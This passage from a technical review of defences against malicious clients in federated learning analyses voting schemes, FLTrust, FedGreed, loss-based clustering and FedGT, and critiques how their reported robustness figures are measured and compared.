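Even an honest panel can let a model deteriorate if it compares each model only with the previous one. Under the 5% tolerance used by Dong and colleagues, an attacker can reduce the score to 95% of its previous value in every round without causing a rejection. A score of 0.90 could fall to 0.54 in ten rounds and to 0.44 in 14, even if every voter applies the rule correctly.

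The attacker would need a malicious proposer in most of these rounds, and with 20 malicious clients out of 50 and five proposers, 93% of rounds have at least one. The scheme averages updates with plain FedAvg, so a single proposer can largely determine the result by scaling its update. Its own verification data would help it estimate how far the score will fall. Accepted proposers keep their stakes, so the token system does not penalise this strategy. Honest rounds would recover some of the loss.

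Dong and colleagues do not prove a limit on the total loss. They argue that an attacker is increasingly unlikely to keep fooling randomly selected voters with private data, but an attack that stays within the tolerance does not have to fool anyone. Their experiments used a milder attack, in which malicious clients trained on wrong labels while keeping their parameters close to the previous global model. With five malicious clients, the panel first rejected a model around round 32. About 13 of the earlier rounds would be expected to include a malicious proposer, so the panel probably accepted several poisoned averages before then. Final scores stayed high, which suggests that honest training made up for these losses.

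The tolerance ε cannot be zero, because scores fluctuate during honest training. The researchers report that a very small ε slows convergence, while a large one leaves most malicious clients in the system. The best score of any accepted model would be a better benchmark, because it would limit the total fall to about 5% on the voters' data. But that score may be partly luck, so this rule would reject more honest models.

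The published rule uses the previous round's score as the benchmark but does not specify what happens if the panel rejected that round's model. If the rejected model's score became the benchmark, an attacker could submit a terrible model, have it rejected, and get a slightly less terrible one accepted in the next round. The benchmark should therefore change only when the panel accepts a model.

2PRASHB has no tolerance for malicious clients to exploit, but it also doesn't compare the candidates with the current model, so the global model gets worse whenever both candidates are worse than the current one. Adding the current model as a third candidate would bring back vote splitting. A separate vote on whether to accept the winner would avoid that, but it would require another exchange of messages in every round.

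## Checking updates with data held by the server

A vote among clients requires honest clients to outnumber malicious ones or, as in LiD-FL, a list of models long enough to include a minority's choice. A server with clean labelled data needs neither, because it can test the clients' updates and decide by itself.

Such a server can also cope with a malicious majority. Suppose six of ten clients' models label every 3 as a 6, and the other four label 3s correctly. A server without data can detect only that the two groups disagree, and the larger one looks normal. With a few dozen correctly labelled digits, the server can find out which group is right, however small it is. The defence then depends on the quality of the server's data instead of the number of honest clients.

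### FLTrust

*FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) gives the server a small, clean training set called the root data set.

1. While the clients train, the server trains the global model on the root data and obtains its own update.
2. It gives each client's update a trust score, which is the cosine of the angle between that update and the server's. An update in the same direction scores 1, one at 60 degrees scores 0.5, and one at 90 degrees or more scores 0.
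3. It rescales every client's update to the length of its own, so multiplying an update by 100 gains an attacker nothing.
4. It averages the rescaled updates, weighted by their trust scores.

In the main experiments, the root data were 100 examples drawn at random from the training data, and the clients received the rest, so the server's data had the same distribution as the clients' combined data. With 20% malicious clients, FLTrust's error rate under untargeted attacks was at most four percentage points higher than FedAvg's without an attack, on all six data sets. On a non-IID version of MNIST, FLTrust withstood existing attacks with up to 90% malicious clients. It withstood an attack designed specifically for it with up to roughly 40% to 60% malicious clients, depending on the data set. The baselines were FedAvg, Krum, the median and the trimmed mean, none of which used the root data.

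A hundred examples are enough to check updates but not to train a good model. On the same version of MNIST, a model trained only on the root data reached 79% accuracy, while FLTrust reached 95% when there was no attack.

Cao and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the error for any number of malicious clients, assuming a strongly convex loss (one with a single minimum and no flat regions) and root data from the same distribution as the clients' data. But the bound includes a term that grows with the square root of the ratio of parameters to root examples. That square root is 100 for a network with a million parameters and 100 root examples, so the theorem guarantees little for deep networks.

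### How FedGreed selects models

FLTrust compares the directions of updates. Kritharakis, Makris and colleagues (2025), in *FedGreed*, have the server try out the clients' models instead.

1. Each client trains the global model on its own data and sends back the result.
2. The server computes each model's loss on its verification data and ranks the models from lowest loss to highest.
3. It averages the best two models, the best three, and so on up to all n. Together with the best single model, this gives n candidates.
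4. It computes the loss of every candidate and keeps the one with the lowest loss as the new global model.

The last candidate is the plain average of all clients' models, so the server can still use everyone's work if nobody is malicious. Ranking the models first reduces computation, since with ten clients the server checks ten candidates instead of all 1,023 possible subsets.

For example, suppose a model has one parameter w, and its loss on the server's data is (w − 2)². The server does not know this formula and can only measure the loss. Clients A and B are honest and send 2.3 and 1.6. Clients C, D and E are malicious and all send 5.0.

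| Models averaged | Average | Loss on server data |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.30 | 0.090 |
| **A, B** | **1.95** | **0.003** |
| A, B, C | 2.97 | 0.934 |
| A, B, C, D | 3.48 | 2.176 |
| All five | 3.78 | 3.168 |

The server keeps 1.95, although 60% of the clients are malicious. The median would have been 5.0.

The published description is ambiguous about when the selection stops. In the text, the server chooses the best of all n candidates, but in the pseudocode, it stops at the first average that fails to lower the loss. The two rules give the same result in this example, but they can differ. If the three best models were 2.3, 2.4 and 1.5, the average of the first two would have a higher loss than the first alone (0.123 against 0.090). Under the pseudocode, the server would stop there and keep 2.3, even though adding the third model lowers the loss to 0.004.

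Under either rule, the chosen model's loss on the server's data is no higher than that of the best honest client's model. So a malicious model can be chosen only if it does at least as well on that data as every honest one, and Kritharakis and colleagues argue that such a model does little harm. Their argument holds if the loss on the server's data is close to the loss on the real task. They also state that the method's error is bounded when each round has at least one honest client, but they omit the proof.

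### FedGreed with up to 80% malicious clients

The experiments had ten clients, of which three, five or eight were malicious. Training lasted 50 rounds, and the attack began in the tenth. The accuracies are averages over the rounds under attack and over three runs.

The researchers split the standard test sets of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 in half. The server used 5,000 images from each set to choose models, and the researchers measured accuracy on the other 5,000. This keeps the verification data separate from the test data, but it gives the server a large and representative collection. The average client had only 5,000 or 6,000 images, unevenly spread over the classes.

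The next table gives the accuracies on Fashion-MNIST. Multi-Krum is a version of Krum that averages several low-scoring updates instead of keeping one. The noise attack adds Gaussian noise, as in the tests of the triad.

| Malicious clients (of 10) | Attack | FedGreed, mild skew | Multi-Krum, mild skew | FedGreed, strong skew | Multi-Krum, strong skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Label flipping | 87% | 73% | 78% | 60% |
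| 3 | Noise | 88% | 88% | 19% | 80% |
| 5 | Label flipping | 87% | 54% | 72% | 44% |
| 5 | Noise | 87% | 87% | 12% | 72% |
| 8 | Label flipping | 83% | 1% | 52% | 11% |
| 8 | Noise | 84% | 10% | 11% | 10% |

With mildly skewed data, FedGreed lost only five or six points of accuracy when eight of the ten clients were malicious. It did even better on MNIST, staying near 97%. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy fell from 64% without an attack to 52% under label flipping and 33% under noise.

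With strongly skewed data, noise from just three malicious clients reduced the Fashion-MNIST model's accuracy to below 20%, while Multi-Krum, which had no server data, reached 80%. Kritharakis and colleagues call this vulnerability rare, but accuracy was below 20% in seven of the nine settings that combined noise with strong skew. The exceptions were MNIST with three and with five malicious clients.

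The ranking step is the likely cause. A client with only a few classes trains a model that does badly on the server's full range of classes. Honest models can then have losses as high as those of noisy ones, so the ranking no longer separates them. The results without an attack show that an average of many honest models would perform well, but FedGreed considers only averages built by adding models in ranked order.

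FedGreed's baselines were plain averaging, the trimmed mean, the median, Krum and Multi-Krum. None of them used the server's data, and some could not have worked when more of the clients were malicious. With eight of ten clients malicious, Krum and Multi-Krum have no neighbours left to compare an update with. The trimmed mean dropped only two values at each end, although at least three clients were always malicious. FLTrust, which does use server data, was not a baseline. The comparison therefore shows that having 5,000 clean images helps, but not that FedGreed uses them better than other methods would.

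Another missing baseline is a model trained only on the server's data. With eight malicious clients, the two honest ones hold about 12,000 MNIST images between them on average. A server with 5,000 images might do nearly as well without any clients.

### Clustering clients by loss

*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*, by the same researchers, proposes a simpler selection rule. The server computes each model's loss and splits the losses into two groups with 2-means clustering. The clustering starts with the lowest and highest losses as the two centres, assigns every loss to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats both steps. The server then averages the models in the low-loss group.

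The paper assumes at least one honest client per round, and its proof sketch covers the case in which the server keeps only the model with the lowest measured loss, meaning the loss on the server's own data. Let δ be the largest possible gap between a model's measured loss and its true loss. The chosen model's true loss is at most its measured loss plus δ. Its measured loss is no higher than that of any honest client's model, which is at most that model's true loss plus δ. The chosen model's true loss is therefore at most 2δ higher than that of any honest client's model, however many clients are malicious.

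The actual method averages a whole group, so this argument does not cover it. Suppose three honest models have losses of 0.30, 0.32 and 0.35, and two malicious ones have losses of 1.1 and 9.0. The clustering puts the model with a loss of 9.0 in one group and the remaining four in another, so the malicious model with a loss of 1.1 enters the average. An attacker could sacrifice one client in this way to get another accepted. FedGreed would include the model with a loss of 1.1 only if the resulting average had a lower loss than the other candidates. *FedGreed* says that the clustering method's guarantee requires a known lower limit on the number of honest clients.

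The experiments used ten clients with IID data, five of them malicious. The server held the test images that were not used to measure accuracy, 4,000 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and 5,000 for CIFAR-10. Under label flipping, sign flipping and noise, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was about 65%, compared with 67% without an attack. On the other two data sets, it stayed within 0.25 percentage points of the accuracy without an attack.

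Again, no baseline used the server's data. Multi-Krum, which was given the number of malicious clients, came within half a point of the clustering method in seven of the nine combinations of attack and data set. It failed only under label flipping on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, where its accuracy was 50% and 43%. Clients that flip labels in the same way send similar updates, so Multi-Krum can select them as the honest group, whereas checking their updates against the server's labels reveals the flipping.

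### Testing groups of clients

FLTrust, FedGreed and the clustering method all need each client's individual update, so they cannot run under secure aggregation. *FedGT* (Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for individual updates by testing clients in groups. The idea comes from medical screening, where a laboratory mixes several blood samples and tests the mixture. A negative result means everyone in the group is healthy.

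1. The server assigns the clients to overlapping groups according to a fixed plan.
2. Secure aggregation reveals only the combined model of each group.
3. The server scores each combined model on its verification data. It clusters the groups by this score and by a one-number summary of the model's last layer. It clears the groups in the cluster with the highest average score and marks all others as suspect.
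4. From the pattern of results, the server calculates how likely each client is to be malicious and allows for a 5% chance that any group's result is wrong.
5. It excludes the clients that look malicious, and the remaining clients train one model together.

In the paper's small example, clients 1, 2 and 4 form the first group and clients 2, 3 and 5 form the second. If only the first group is suspect, the server can clear clients 2, 3 and 5, which leaves 1 and 4. If both groups are suspect, client 2 alone could be responsible, or clients 1 and 3 together. More groups with different overlaps help the server distinguish between such possibilities.

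FedGT uses its groups only to find the attackers, not to vote as FLCert's groups do. In the experiments, finding them took a single round, after which the honest clients from suspect groups could rejoin the common training instead of staying with an attacker. Overlap between groups gives FedGT more evidence about each client, whereas in a label vote it lets one malicious client spoil several votes.

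The main experiments had 15 clients in eight groups of four, with up to five malicious clients. The server held 100 examples drawn at random from the data, and the researchers divided the rest among the clients. In one attack on CIFAR-10, malicious clients labelled horses as deer. With five malicious clients and no defence, the trained model labelled nearly 40% of the horses in the test set as deer. FedGT reduced this to 18% in a cautious version that excludes only the estimated number of malicious clients, and to 5% in a stricter version that excludes more clients, including more honest ones. A robust average based on the geometric median, which also works with secure aggregation, reduced it to 25%. When the attackers instead shifted every label by one, FedGT did about as well as that average with up to four malicious clients and worse with five.

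The other defences in the comparison, the geometric median and Multi-Krum, did not have the server's data, though Multi-Krum was given the number of malicious clients. FedGT had a further advantage in the horse-and-deer test because the server scored the groups by how well they recognised the attacked class. Xhemrishi and colleagues say that a server could find the attacked class by monitoring every class.

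Even with data on the server, FedGT needs a clear honest majority. The server can tell from a group's combined model only whether the group contains a malicious client, so the method needs some groups without any. The clean-subset formula gives an average of about 1.2 clean groups out of eight when five of 15 clients are malicious, and 0.4 when seven are. With seven, there is therefore no clean group at least 59% of the time. When no group is clean, a perfect test would mark every group as suspect, and FedGT would exclude every client. The test used in the experiments makes the opposite mistake, because it always clears the best-scoring cluster, including any malicious clients in it.

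In the main experiments, malicious clients poison their data before training and then follow the protocol. Xhemrishi and colleagues also tried an attack in which malicious clients choose new false labels in every round, and FedGT outperformed the geometric median and Multi-Krum against it on CIFAR-10 and ISIC2019, a set of skin-lesion photographs. Those clients were already attacking when the server ran its test. A single test would miss a client that started attacking only afterwards. Xhemrishi and colleagues note that the server could repeat the test every round, though this would require more communication.

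### When the server's data are unrepresentative or wrong

Of these four methods, only FLTrust was tested with different amounts and quality of server data. Its results on non-IID MNIST changed little when the root data set grew from 100 to 500 examples, but the mix of classes mattered far more. Cao and colleagues kept the root data set at 100 examples and increased the share of one class, with 20% of clients malicious. The table shows accuracy without an attack and under the most damaging attack tested.

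| Share of one class in the root data | MNIST, no attack | MNIST, worst attack | CIFAR-10, no attack | CIFAR-10, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (balanced) | 95% | 94% | 82% | 80% |
| 40% | 94% | 92% | 82% | 73% |
| 60% | 92% | 87% | 79% | 32% |
| 80% | 89% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 100% | 20% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

At 80%, the server still has about two examples of each of the other nine digits. With these, the model reaches 89% accuracy on MNIST when nobody attacks, but the server cannot tell honest updates from malicious ones. An operator who tested only without an attack would miss the problem. When the root data contain a single class, the defence itself ruins the model, because the server rejects the directions of updates from honest clients whose data contain the other classes.

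The server's data may also lack just one class. If it has no pictures of a 7, a model that labels every 7 as a 1 has the same loss on that data as one that labels 7s correctly. FedGreed and the clustering method could then accept the faulty model and reject an honest client whose data are mostly 7s. Small samples can easily miss rare classes. In ISIC2019, two classes each make up about 1% of the images, so a random sample of 100 has about a 37% chance of missing a given one of them.

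On the same data set, ISIC2019, FedGT flagged some honest clients with unusual data as malicious. Excluding them sometimes improved overall accuracy, and in some tests FedGT did better than a defence given the exact list of malicious clients. But the stricter version of FedGT excluded too many clients, which lowered accuracy when three or more were malicious. Excluding a hospital with unusual patients may also remove the data that the other hospitals need most.

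A few random labelling errors in the server's data raise the loss of all models by similar amounts, so the ranking should mostly survive. Systematic errors are more dangerous. If an insider labels the server's 7s as 1s, a malicious model that makes the same mistake will score better than an honest one. Cao and colleagues say that FLTrust may not withstand poisoned root data and suggest that employees create and label the examples by hand. That is practical for 100 digits but harder for medical images, which experts must label.

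Even perfect server data cannot reveal a backdoor if they don't contain its trigger. As in the attack on the triad, a malicious client could send a backdoored model that performs very well on clean data and may even have the lowest loss of all. FedGreed would then rank it first and include it in every candidate. If no average had a lower loss, the backdoored model would become the global model unchanged. The argument that a malicious model with a low loss does little harm fails here because the loss on clean data does not measure the backdoor's harm. None of the tests of FedGreed or the clustering method included a backdoor.

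FLTrust resisted a backdoor attack, although its root data contained no trigger. With 20% malicious clients on CIFAR-10, the attack success rate was 2% under FLTrust, compared with 96% under the median and the trimmed mean. But the malicious clients in this attack multiplied their updates by the number of clients, an advantage that FLTrust removes by rescaling updates. Cao and colleagues also designed an attack specifically for FLTrust, but it was untargeted, so their results do not show how well FLTrust would resist a backdoor whose updates are of normal length and point in nearly the same direction as the server's.

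## Why the reported robustness figures cannot be compared directly

The malicious shares reported for the schemes described so far range from 9% to 90%. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers assumed and measured. The table lists each scheme's main or highest figure with the conditions behind it.

| Scheme | Who decides, and on what | Verification data | Guarantee | Malicious share reported | What the figure means |
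|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble federated learning | Models vote on each label | None | Certificate for each input | 27% (8 of 30) | Some inputs still have a certificate |
| FLCert-D | Models vote on each label | None | Certificate for each input | 10% | 81% certified accuracy on MNIST, IID data |
| CARVY-FL | Models vote on each label | None | Certificate, if clients turn malicious only after grouping | 9% | Over 60% certified accuracy on MNIST, two digits per client |
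| Triad of defences | Each client picks a model, then the models vote | Clients | None | 90% | Malicious clients pick honestly; about 50% if they do not |
| 2PRASHB | Clients vote between two candidates | Clients | Error bound for one candidate | 40% | 61% accuracy under the worst attack tested, IID data |
| Blockchain panel | Random clients accept or reject a model | Voters | Theorem about token incentives | 40% | Malicious proposers, honest voters |
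| BaFFLe | Ten random clients accept or reject a model | Voters | None | 30% | Share of the voters, not of all clients |
| LiD-FL | All clients vote on which models to keep | Clients | Convergence for strongly convex losses and IID data | 60% (80% also tested) | Accuracy of the best model in the list |
| FLTrust | Server weights the updates | Server, 100 examples | Error bound for strongly convex losses | 90% | Existing attacks; 40% to 60% under an adapted one |
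| FedGreed | Server picks an average | Server, 5,000 images | Error bound stated without proof | 80% | Two simple attacks, mildly skewed data |
| FedGT | Server tests groups of clients | Server, 100 examples | No accuracy bound | 33% (5 of 15) | Mostly data poisoning |

Ranking the schemes by these shares would be misleading, even for two very similar schemes. When *CARVY-FL* compared its method directly with the random grouping that FLCert-D uses, its method tolerated nearly twice as many malicious clients. Yet FLCert-D has the higher reported figure, with 81% certified accuracy at a 10% malicious share, compared with just over 60% at 9% for CARVY-FL. FLCert-D's figure came from IID data and 500 groups, while the direct comparison used only 20 groups and gave each client data for two digits.

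### Proved bounds and test results

A certificate and an experiment approach the same unknown quantity from opposite sides. For a given number of malicious clients,

certified accuracy ≤ accuracy under the worst possible attack ≤ accuracy under the worst attack tested.

FLCert-D's 81% means that no attack by 100 malicious clients out of 1,000 can reduce accuracy on those test images below 81%. FedGreed reached 83% on Fashion-MNIST with eight malicious clients out of ten, but that figure is only an upper bound on its worst-case accuracy, because an untested attack might reduce accuracy to 10%.

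A rule's reported robustness depends on the attacks chosen to test it, and changing the attack can reverse the ranking of two rules. Li and colleagues compared two rules that group updates by direction and average the larger group. The newer one, ClippedClustering, first shortens unusually long updates. With 25% malicious clients on IID CIFAR-10 data, the older rule reached 77% accuracy under the A Little Is Enough attack, while ClippedClustering fell to 10%, the level of random guessing. Under random noise, the older rule fell to 10% and ClippedClustering reached 74%.

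Those results used FedSGD, in which each client sends a single gradient per round. The choice of training algorithm matters as much as the choice of attack. Under the A Little Is Enough attack, the median reached 10% with FedSGD and 76% with FedAvg, on the same data set and with the same share of malicious clients.

Whether a defence appears to work can depend on whether it is measured by loss or accuracy. In one run on non-IID MNIST data with 15% malicious clients, the loss rose past 100,000 while accuracy stayed at 92%. Accuracy measures only whether the top label is right, whereas the loss also depends on how confident the model is in each label. Voters who compare losses, as in 2PRASHB and LiD-FL, might therefore reject a model with high accuracy.

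### A share of which clients?

Li and colleagues had all 20 clients take part in every round, so the malicious share was always 25%. When the server selects clients at random, the share varies from round to round. If 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws ten per round, malicious clients are a majority in about 15% of rounds, and the chance of at least one such round in the first 20 is 96%. If 25 of the 100 are malicious, they are a majority in 1.4% of rounds, or about nine rounds in a run of 600, the length of Li and colleagues' FedAvg runs.

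Other experiments fix the number of malicious clients in each round. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, object that this gives the attacker far more influence than random selection would. They calculate that an attacker who wants at least four malicious clients among the ten selected in 99% of rounds must control 71 clients out of 100. (If the server draws without replacement, 69 are enough.) So "40% malicious" can describe an attacker who controls 40 clients in 100 or, if the experiment guarantees four malicious clients in every round, one who would need about 70 under random selection.

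The number of clients also affects how hard it is to withstand a given share of malicious ones. FedGreed's experiments divided MNIST among ten clients, so the average client had 6,000 images. In the main FLCert experiments, 1,000 clients had 60 each. When eight of FedGreed's ten clients are malicious, each honest one may still have enough data to train a good digit model alone, at least if its classes are well mixed. The task is then easy for a defence that only has to find one good model. With 60 images per client, even a defence that always found the best client's model would get only a weak one.

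### Different data for checking and training

The amount of verification data varies from 100 examples in FLTrust to 5,000 in FedGreed. Schemes that leave the checking to clients keep this data off the server, which matters for privacy and trust, but they do not necessarily use less of it. In the triad's MNIST experiment, each of the 50 clients set aside 200 images, or 10,000 in total. In their experiments with LiD-FL, Liu and colleagues gave 35 clients about 7,200 validation images between them. Even when 60% of those clients are malicious, the honest ones hold about 2,900 images, many times the number on FLTrust's server.

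The clients' training data can affect the result more than the choice of defence does. The next table shows Li and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 with FedAvg and five malicious clients out of 20. In the non-IID version, many clients lack some classes. "Worst attack" is the lowest accuracy across six attacks.

| Aggregation rule | IID, no attack | IID, worst attack | Non-IID, no attack | Non-IID, worst attack |
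|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 72% | 55% | 27% | 10% |
| Median | 81% | 65% | 58% | 17% |
| Trimmed mean | 81% | 61% | 63% | 19% |
| ClippedClustering | 80% | 63% | 63% | 24% |

Under the worst attack, each rule does 39 to 48 percentage points worse on non-IID data than on IID data. The best and worst rules differ by at most 14 points on either kind of data. A mediocre defence tested on IID data will therefore tend to look better than a good one tested on non-IID data.

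### Malicious votes and the best model in a list

The triad's 90% and the blockchain panel's 40% come from experiments in which malicious clients could attack only through their updates, while the 2PRASHB and LiD-FL experiments included false votes.

Measured robustness also depends on how malicious clients distribute their votes. Liu and colleagues tried two voting strategies against LiD-FL, which deletes the model with the fewest votes. In one, every malicious client voted for the model with the highest loss, and in the other, each voted at random for any model except the best. Their main results use the first strategy, which was more damaging in most tests. But under one of the attacks they ran on FEMNIST, with 60% malicious clients, accuracy was 72% under concentrated votes and 60% under scattered ones. Scattered votes help all the best model's rivals at once, instead of keeping one bad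 model in the list. A test with only one voting strategy can therefore miss the larger drop in accuracy.

LiD-FL's accuracy is also hard to compare because the method outputs a list of models, and the reported figure describes only the best one. After training, each client tested every model in the list on local test data. The researchers averaged each model's accuracy over all clients and reported the highest average, which is the accuracy a user would get by always picking the right model. In practice, a client has to choose using its own validation data, about 200 images on average. For a model that is 72% accurate, the standard error with that many images is about three percentage points, which is precise enough to reject a ruined model but not to separate two models of similar quality.

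### What surveys of evaluations have found

These problems extend well beyond voting schemes. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 defence papers and identified six common flaws in their experiments.

| Flaw | How common it is | How it distorts the result |
|---|---|---|
| Data sets that are hard to attack | About 30% rely only on MNIST | The defence gets credit for the data set's own robustness |
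| IID client data | About 50% | Honest updates resemble one another, so malicious ones stand out |
| Slow training algorithm (FedSGD) | About 40% | The attacker has more time to do damage |
| Small populations | Only 24% test the large populations typical of phones | The test leaves out random selection and the cost of scaling up |
| Simple attacks | About 40% | The defence never faces a capable attacker |
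| Only overall accuracy | Only 4% evaluate clients separately | Clients or classes that the model fails can go unnoticed |

Overall accuracy alone is especially likely to mislead when the voting clients hold non-IID data. A system that misclassifies every image of two digits can still score 80% on a balanced ten-digit test set, but it would be useless to the clients who hold those two digits.

A weak attack can make any defence look good, so surviving one is not evidence that the defence adds anything. In a test by Khan and colleagues with 342,477 Stack Overflow users, 50 of whom took part in each round, the attack had no effect on plain averaging. In a small-scale test by Li and colleagues, using FedAvg on IID CIFAR-10 data, the A Little Is Enough attack reduced the accuracy of plain averaging only from 80% to 78%.

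Plain averaging is also the comparison that matters most in practice. Of the 14 federated learning platforms that Chen and colleagues list, only three offer a robust aggregation rule such as Krum. They also tested attacks under idealised conditions and under more practical ones, in which 1% to 10% of clients are malicious, the server selects clients at random, and devices and connections differ. Several attacks that had looked consistently strong became weaker or less stable under the practical conditions, or visibly damaged the model's ordinary accuracy.

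This evidence is more about the test conditions than the voting schemes. Chen and colleagues tested attacks against FedAvg without any defence. Khan and colleagues re-examined three defences: the trimmed mean, a method for detecting malicious clients and a method for repairing a model after an attack. Li and colleagues compared eight aggregation rules. None of the three studies ran the same test on a label vote and a model vote.

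### One population: 40 malicious clients in 100

Applying the schemes to one population shows how much their requirements differ. Suppose 40 of 100 clients are malicious.

When a label vote uses random subsets of ten clients, only 0.44% of the subsets contain no malicious client, so if the server trains 500 models, about two of them use such a subset. The certificate requires a gap of 1.99 between the two leading labels' shares of the vote. Because the gap cannot exceed 1, the certificate cannot guarantee any prediction, however good the models are. Dividing the clients into separate groups does not solve the problem. The margin would have to be about 80 votes, which requires at least 80 groups, so at least 60 of the 100 clients would have to train alone.

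The vote may withstand a particular attack even when the certificate is empty. About 64% of the random subsets contain at most four malicious clients, so honest clients are a majority in them. If the server combined each subset's updates with the median, and the median withstood the attack in all of those subsets, the correct label could win most of the votes. No proof guarantees this outcome, and a stronger attack might prevent it.

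In a model vote between a good and a bad candidate, the 40 malicious clients vote for the bad one. The good one needs 51 votes, so at most nine of the 60 honest clients may choose wrongly. If honest voters make mistakes independently, the result depends heavily on how often they do:

| Chance that an honest voter is wrong | Chance that the good model wins |
|---|---|
| 5% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 93% |
| 20% | 21% |

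Honest voters with an average error rate of 20% still judge well individually, but the good model usually loses the vote. Their mistakes would probably not be independent on non-IID data.

LiD-FL can tolerate more mistakes if it keeps a longer list. For an honest share of 60%, the minimum list has one place, so each vote is between two models and the good one again needs 51 votes. With three places, each vote is among four models, and 26 votes guarantee that a model stays in the list. It is much easier to get 26 votes than 51 from the 60 honest voters, but each client must choose among three models at the end.

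If the server's data are representative, FedGreed can rank the 60 honest models above any harmful models that perform worse on those data. The same method would work with ten honest models.

With 40 malicious clients, one defence gives a certificate that guarantees nothing, another uses a vote that depends on honest voters being accurate and agreeing with each other, and a third uses a server check that depends on representative data. A single figure such as "tolerates 40%" would omit these differences.

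### An illustration: two classes missing from the server's data

If the server's verification data contain no 8s or 9s, the ranking could reverse. The example below shows how with invented numbers, and it ranks models by accuracy instead of loss to keep the arithmetic simple.

A typical honest model correctly classifies 92% of the images of each digit. It sometimes misclassifies a 3 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9. The malicious clients submit a similar model that never outputs 8 or 9, so it avoids those mistakes and reaches 95% accuracy on the digits 0 to 7, but it gets every 8 and 9 wrong. A third model comes from an honest client whose training data is mostly 8s and 9s.

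| Model | Accuracy on 0–7 | Accuracy on 8–9 | Accuracy on all digits | Rank with all digits | Rank without 8s and 9s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical honest client | 92% | 92% | 92% | 1 | 2 |
| Honest client with mostly 8s and 9s | 80% | 98% | 84% | 2 | 3 |
| Malicious client | 95% | 0% | 76% | 3 | 1 |

The malicious model moves from last place to first, and the honest client with the missing digits drops to last. If all 40 malicious clients send the same model, those copies take the first 40 places. Under FedGreed's published pseudocode, the first model would be compared with the average of the first two. Because the two are identical, averaging would bring no improvement, so the malicious model would be kept and the 60 honest clients would have no influence on the result.

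The ranking of the defences can also reverse. FedGreed could well beat the median when the server's data is complete. If that data lacks the 8s and 9s, the median may be the better choice, because with 60 honest clients out of 100 it keeps every parameter within the range of the honest values.

A client vote would solve the problem only if each voter had images of every digit. The 60 honest clients could then detect that the malicious model fails on 8s and 9s. If each client held just two digits, as in the CARVY-FL experiments, and each pair of digits was equally common, only 12 honest clients would have 8s and 9s. The malicious model would do slightly better on the images held by the other 48. With their votes and those of the 40 malicious clients, it could win by 88 to 12.

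### A fair test

A fair comparison would use the same client data sets, model architecture, malicious clients and random seeds for every scheme. It would also use the same amount of training, because an ensemble of 500 models and a single global model can require very different amounts of computation. Researchers could fix the total number of training steps per client and separately report how much communication each scheme requires and how much computation it uses for prediction.

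Every method should also have access to the same verification data. Researchers could take 1,000 labelled images from the training set, leaving the test set untouched. FLTrust and FedGreed would use them on the server. Schemes that check models on clients could receive them as extra client data. Schemes without any checks could train on them through one trusted client, an arrangement Kritharakis and colleagues mention as a possibility for FedGreed's server. Comparing the results with a model trained only on these images would show whether federated training adds any benefit. Repeating the runs without these images would show how the schemes perform without trusted data.

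Experiments should then vary the size and quality of the verification data, perhaps from ten images to several thousand, with versions in which one class dominates, two classes are missing or some labels are wrong. The clients' validation data should vary in the same way, because voters with unrepresentative data can fail just as a server can.

Tests should also vary the malicious share, from well below 1% to 90%. Researchers disagree about which part of that range is realistic. Li and colleagues describe a dispute in which one side puts the share of compromised clients at around 0.01%, because hacking many devices is expensive, and the other replies that an attacker can add fake clients instead. Khan and colleagues use 20% because earlier studies did. Plotting a curve over the whole range avoids having to settle this. For each point on the curve, researchers should report the malicious share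 of all clients, of a typical round and of the voters, and they should test both full participation and random selection.

The attacks must be strong enough to damage plain averaging, and at least one should be adapted to each defence. For a voting scheme, the adapted attack should target every step a malicious client can influence, including updates, votes, the choice of a model and the formation of groups. Li and colleagues adapted an attack to their own ClippedClustering rule. With FedSGD and IID data, the rule withstood it with up to 15% malicious clients, but on non-IID data training diverged at 15%. The test should not assume that malicious clients need to coordinate. In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) report that malicious clients acting independently got past eight defences.

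Papers should report the average, the spread and the worst run across seeds. They should also cover more than the final round, since accuracy can swing from one round to the next. Chen and colleagues propose reporting the mean and standard deviation over the last 10% of rounds. If accuracy alternates between 90% and 50%, the final round may show either value, but their method gives a mean of about 70% and a standard deviation of about 20 points. Reporting accuracy for each class and each client would reveal failures that are not visible in the average. If a defence produces a list of models, the relevant accuracy is that of the model each client selects.

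Each curve can then yield a breakdown point, the smallest malicious share at which the defence fails. For plain averaging the theoretical value is one client. An experiment needs a definition of failure, for instance that accuracy under the worst attack is more than ten points below the same system's accuracy without an attack. Applied to Kritharakis and colleagues' results for FedGreed, which cover malicious shares of 30%, 50% and 80%, this rule gives the following breakdown points:

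| Data set | Mildly skewed data | Strongly skewed data |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Above 80% | Between 50% and 80% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Above 80% | 30% or lower |
| CIFAR-10 | Between 50% and 80% | 30% or lower |

The breakdown points for a single method therefore range from 30% or lower to above 80%, even though the same researchers tested it under the same definition of failure. These estimates probably overstate the method's robustness, because they come from two simple attacks and three runs per setting, and adding a stronger attack could only lower them.
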